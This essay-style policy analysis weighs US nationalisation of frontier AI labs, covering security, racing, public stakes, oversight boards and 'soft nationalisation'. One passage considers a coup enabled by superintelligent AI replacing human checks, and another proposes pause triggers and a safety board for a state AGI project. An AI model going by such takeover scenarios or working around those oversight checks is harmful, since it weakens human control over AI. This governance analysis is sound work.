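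The government might get much the same result without buying or seizing anything. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, points out that the Defense Production Act lets the president control how scarce goods are distributed and make companies accept defence contracts. The president could perhaps direct so many chips to a state project that nobody else could train a frontier model. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work without Congress or the courts. Belfield reads the Act more narrowly, as a way to put government orders ahead of other customers'.

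### Theft, racing and profit

RAND's finding that no developer could stop the most capable states without help supports a state project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, considers security almost a sufficient reason for one. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he calls for extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on researchers' freedom to leave. Belfield describes staff under such security working in cramped, windowless rooms without personal phones, answering questions about money and sex, and needing permission to attend conferences abroad. A firm that imposed all this alone would lose staff to its rivals, and American law forbids it to turn away foreign citizens unless the government requires it to.

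But the government could require all this of private firms by law. The state also isn't reliably good at keeping secrets. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, probably Chinese, had stolen its records on more than 21 million people, including background checks for security clearances. In 2017 an unidentified group published hacking tools stolen from the NSA, and North Korean hackers used one of them in an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain.

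A better argument for state development is that it could reduce racing between American firms. Suppose five American firms are within weeks of one another and the best Chinese developer is nine months behind. If one firm stops for six months to work on safety, it falls behind the other four, whereas a project that merged all five could stop for that long and still be three months ahead of China. This works only if the state prevents other American firms from continuing. A law that made all five firms stop at once would also work, and would let them stay private.

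A state project would have no shareholders pressing it to release a model early, but governments have other reasons to rush. The Manhattan Project began because its scientists feared Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left, but almost everyone else carried on, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI project to keep the option of stopping if the evidence shows it can't control what it is building. The nuclear precedent suggests that stopping would be very hard once thousands of people and hundreds of billions of dollars were committed.

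Public ownership could also give the public a share of the profits, but that doesn't require the state to build anything. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on big AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a public fund with voting rights and board seats. Altman met Sanders to say that he liked the idea but not the percentage, according to Cappelletti and Kim's *Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* (2026). Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (2026) says that Altman has since suggested 5 per cent of each leading company. Hill and Menke calculate that a 5 per cent stake in the six companies would bring in about $1.4 trillion over a decade if the government sold a tenth of the shares each year and share prices rose by 10 per cent annually.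 That is about $4,000 per American, or $400 a year.

### The project that was due by 2028

Aschenbrenner presented his state project mainly as a forecast. He expected Washington to become frightened in about 2026 or 2027, after a demonstration such as a model hacking critical systems by itself. The leading laboratories would then "voluntarily" merge, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The project would be under way by 2027 or 2028, and he thought it might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing more than literal nationalisation. He compared the change to March 2020, when the country went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks.

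Aschenbrenner was right about much of what would frighten Washington. In 2026, AI models hacked real companies and found weaknesses in cryptography that alarmed the NSA. There are also signs of the defence relationship he described. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the NSA to help with cyber operations against China. But the laboratories haven't merged. OpenAI and Anthropic have both filed to go public, and the Pentagon has tried to stop its contractors from doing business with Anthropic, even though the company would be highly valuable to any national project. Aschenbrenner's deadline is still two years away, so he may yet be right, but so far the government has moved in small steps and sometimes reversed them.

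A few months after his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. This was the first of 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, as MeriTalk noted. Despite the name, the commission mostly wanted to give private AI, cloud and data-centre companies long government contracts and the Pentagon's highest priority rating, which puts a project's orders ahead of other orders. It cited the race with China as justification, but critics objected that it gave little evidence that China had a crash programme to build AGI.

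Congress has not created a state programme to develop frontier AI. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 and the White House likened to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy is combining its laboratories' computers and data with private companies' models to speed up scientific research. The mission is not meant to produce a state-owned rival to Claude or ChatGPT. A Senate bill, S. 2938, would require the department to study nationalisation as an option.

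### Opposite reasons to nationalise

In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) propose that the US nationalize the two companies only if investors lose faith in them. They think this could happen because models are expensive to train and soon out of date, and because Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only a few months behind. The government would turn the companies' research operations into national laboratories, and local or regional utilities would run the computers. Schneier and Sanders consider AGI a fanciful goal and want the public laboratories to focus on being useful.

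In a crash, the state could buy the companies cheaply, but it would also get less control than it might expect. If rival models are nearly as good, nationalising two developers would create a useful public service but leave most frontier development outside state control. Schneier and Sanders also want to pay researchers like civil servants and let anyone dissatisfied leave. Most of the laboratories they cite as a model don't pay researchers this way. Contractors run 16 of the Energy Department's 17 national laboratories, partly because civil-service rules make it hard to hire scientists.

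Spencer Ackerman wants nationalisation because he thinks AI is dangerous and its owners are untrustworthy. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. It takes the 50-casualty threshold in Anthropic's draft bill as permission to harm up to 50 people. This is unfair because the threshold only determines when the government could stop a release, and other laws would still cover smaller disasters. Ackerman's better evidence is that Evan Hubinger, a senior Anthropic researcher, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent.

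Ackerman also suspects that such warnings may be marketing, meant to raise the companies' value before they sell shares. If so, AI may not be a weapon of mass destruction, and his remaining argument would be his distrust of the owners. The difference between the two calls also affects the budget, because anyone who fears a catastrophe can't wait for a crash and would have to buy the companies at or near their highest price.

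### Foreign researchers and a nervous Beijing

According to Ball, foreign citizens make up as much as half of the research staff at frontier laboratories, and he doubts that a government project could employ them. He also doubts that taxpayers who already dislike privately funded data centres would spend hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars on public ones. He thinks nationalisation would destroy the dynamism that keeps America ahead.

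The Manhattan Project shows that a state can employ foreigners if it wants them enough. Enrico Fermi, who built the first reactor, was an Italian citizen and legally an enemy alien when he started. But employing foreigners also carries a risk of espionage. Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the most damaging of the Soviet spies, was a German refugee with British citizenship who came with the British team. An AI project would need many more foreigners, and they would have well-paid alternatives that physicists in 1943 did not have. Ball's point about money is weaker against a partnership like Belfield's, because companies and investors would pay part of the cost.

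A government project could also make the race with China more dangerous, because China might fear that the United States would use advanced AI for a surprise attack. Belfield thinks that a rival who couldn't win the race would have to accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten to escalate through sabotage, blockades or even military strikes. Stalin chose to catch up, making the Soviet Union's small wartime atomic programme a top priority two weeks after Hiroshima. According to The Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic and the engineers at the NSA as proof that Washington won't let private firms stand in the way of its security interests, and an official American project would reinforce that view.

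On the other hand, one project may be easier to negotiate about than several companies. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project develop ways to verify limits on AI, including controls inside chips. Belfield suggests that an allied project could show rivals edited versions of its safety tests, since it would have to produce those for its own members anyway.

### Power without a regulator

Aschenbrenner thinks that the head of a private company with superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, might be able to overthrow the government. He would rather rely on the constitution, the courts and generals who refuse illegal orders. But he says a company's employees couldn't stop such a coup, because AI would have replaced most of them by then. The same would be true of the government's employees. A president whose officials and soldiers were mostly AI systems would need far fewer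 people to follow orders. So the checks that make the state look safer than a company may weaken as AI becomes more capable.

The state would also supervise itself, as the AEC did when it both promoted and regulated reactors. The NRC now licenses private reactors but not the nuclear weapons plants, whose safety the Department of Energy still mostly oversees itself. In December 1949 the Hanford plant deliberately released a large cloud of radioactive iodine to help the air force learn how to detect Soviet plutonium production, and the people living downwind didn't find out until 1986. In 1989 the FBI raided the government's Rocky Flats plant near Denver over environmental crimes, and the contractor later pleaded guilty and paid $18.5 million. Congress had created an independent safety board for the weapons plants in 1988, but the board can only make recommendations, which the energy secretary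 may reject.

Hastings-Woodhouse would give an AGI project a stronger board. Congress would grant it legal authority to approve or forbid important steps, such as training a new model or giving an existing one wider access to computer systems. Her other safeguards are meant to make sure the board hears about problems:

- Technical teams would report at regular intervals, whenever effective training computation grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list. A report would be due well before a model became dangerous enough to stop.
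- Both engineers and managers could trigger an emergency pause, and work would resume after each formal checkpoint only if a safety case supported it.
- Employees who disagreed could have someone else argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the dispute.
- Internal auditors and a separate risk team would check the people responsible for safety.

For urgent warnings, she suggests copying CRITIC, a system the government set up in 1959 to alert the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

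This is a sensible design, and private developers could use most of it. Its weakness is that everyone involved works for the same government. A president who could choose and dismiss the board's members might get the approval he wanted, and secrecy would keep voters from finding out. Aschenbrenner suggests that the Senate confirm the project's leaders. Congress could also put the board outside the executive branch as far as the courts allow, and give its own committees direct access to the risk team's reports. None of this would fully replace a nuclear-style regulator, which can shut down plants that somebody else runs.

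### Control without ownership

In 2024 some AI governance researchers predicted that the US government would take control of frontier AI gradually, through many separate powers, and would buy or seize the developers only as a last resort. They called this "soft nationalisation". They listed 13 groups of powers that officials might use as national security worries grew. The main ones compare with events like this:

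| Power | By December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring developers | Mostly voluntary, through CAISI's tests and the outside audits promised in the White House accord |
| Choosing who may use a model | Used in June, when Commerce approved a list of organisations for Mythos 5 |
| Stopping deployment | Used for 18 days against Fable 5, while OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request |
| Working jointly with security agencies | Under way, including Anthropic's engineers at the NSA |
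| Restricting research | Requested for cryptography |
| Vetting staff | Under consideration for cryptography |
| Taking shares in developers | Under discussion |
| Limiting training or computing at home | Not used |
| Managing a developer's daily work | Not used |

The forecast has been largely accurate, and events have moved faster than many people expected. It also correctly predicted that the US government wouldn't slow American AI without an international agreement. When AI executives called for a slower pace in autumn 2026, Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of the technology, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

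The forecast's details match events less well. The researchers imagined officials combining powers into a considered strategy, but Lutnick improvised the Fable 5 order and soon withdrew it, so control can shrink as well as grow. The forecast is also hard to disprove. It would have failed if the government had seized a laboratory in 2026 or left the companies entirely alone, but few people expected either, and almost anything in between counts in its favour.

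The Cairo Review, which considers soft nationalisation already under way, expects control to grow in stages. The government first gains information, then requires permission for some activities, and then builds the firms into its defence work. Parts of all three are happening at once, so the order looks doubtful. The Review's list of possible triggers for a full takeover is more useful: a model with an alarming new ability, a big advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on private models, or a shock from abroad such as a Chinese breakthrough. Cost, lawsuits and other obstacles to nationalisation matter most while officials are only moderately worried, and might not stop a government that believed superintelligence was months away.

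The Cairo Review regards China as ahead in practice, although it may be further from formal nationalisation than many Americans think. Beijing already steers its AI firms through licences, purchasing and access to computing, so it has less need to own them. Owning them would also risk driving away the talented people who make them valuable. American controls could unintentionally push foreign companies that have seen Washington switch off Fable 5 towards Chinese models whose weights they can download and keep.

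Soft nationalisation could become ordinary nationalisation through share ownership. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalisation usually begins with stakes, subsidies and security vetoes, and that by this definition it has already begun. Trump's government bought about 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in 2025. According to Dolan, in *Automatic for the people?*, Intel's share price had risen fivefold by June 2026, making the $10 billion stake worth $50 billion. The Cato Institute's *President Trump’s Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* counts 41 companies in which the government has acquired or announced a stake, though only 15 of the deals had fully closed by November. Asked whether OpenAI and Anthropic might be next, Trump said "I might". Anthropic had held no talks about a government stake as of July, and Stan (2026),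 in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, found no legal mechanism for a public stake in OpenAI.

A small stake would give the government little control. The government's stake in Intel came without a board seat, and it didn't need shares in Anthropic to stop Fable 5. But a small stake would create a conflict of interest. At the valuation OpenAI is seeking, 5 per cent of the company would be worth $70 billion. If an official blocked OpenAI's next model and the shares fell by a tenth, the public would lose $7 billion on paper, and the official would certainly face complaints. Kalash would keep the shares in a separate fund with limited voting rights and a firewall between the fund and the regulators. That would help, but the president would still be responsible for both the fund's returns and the decision on release.
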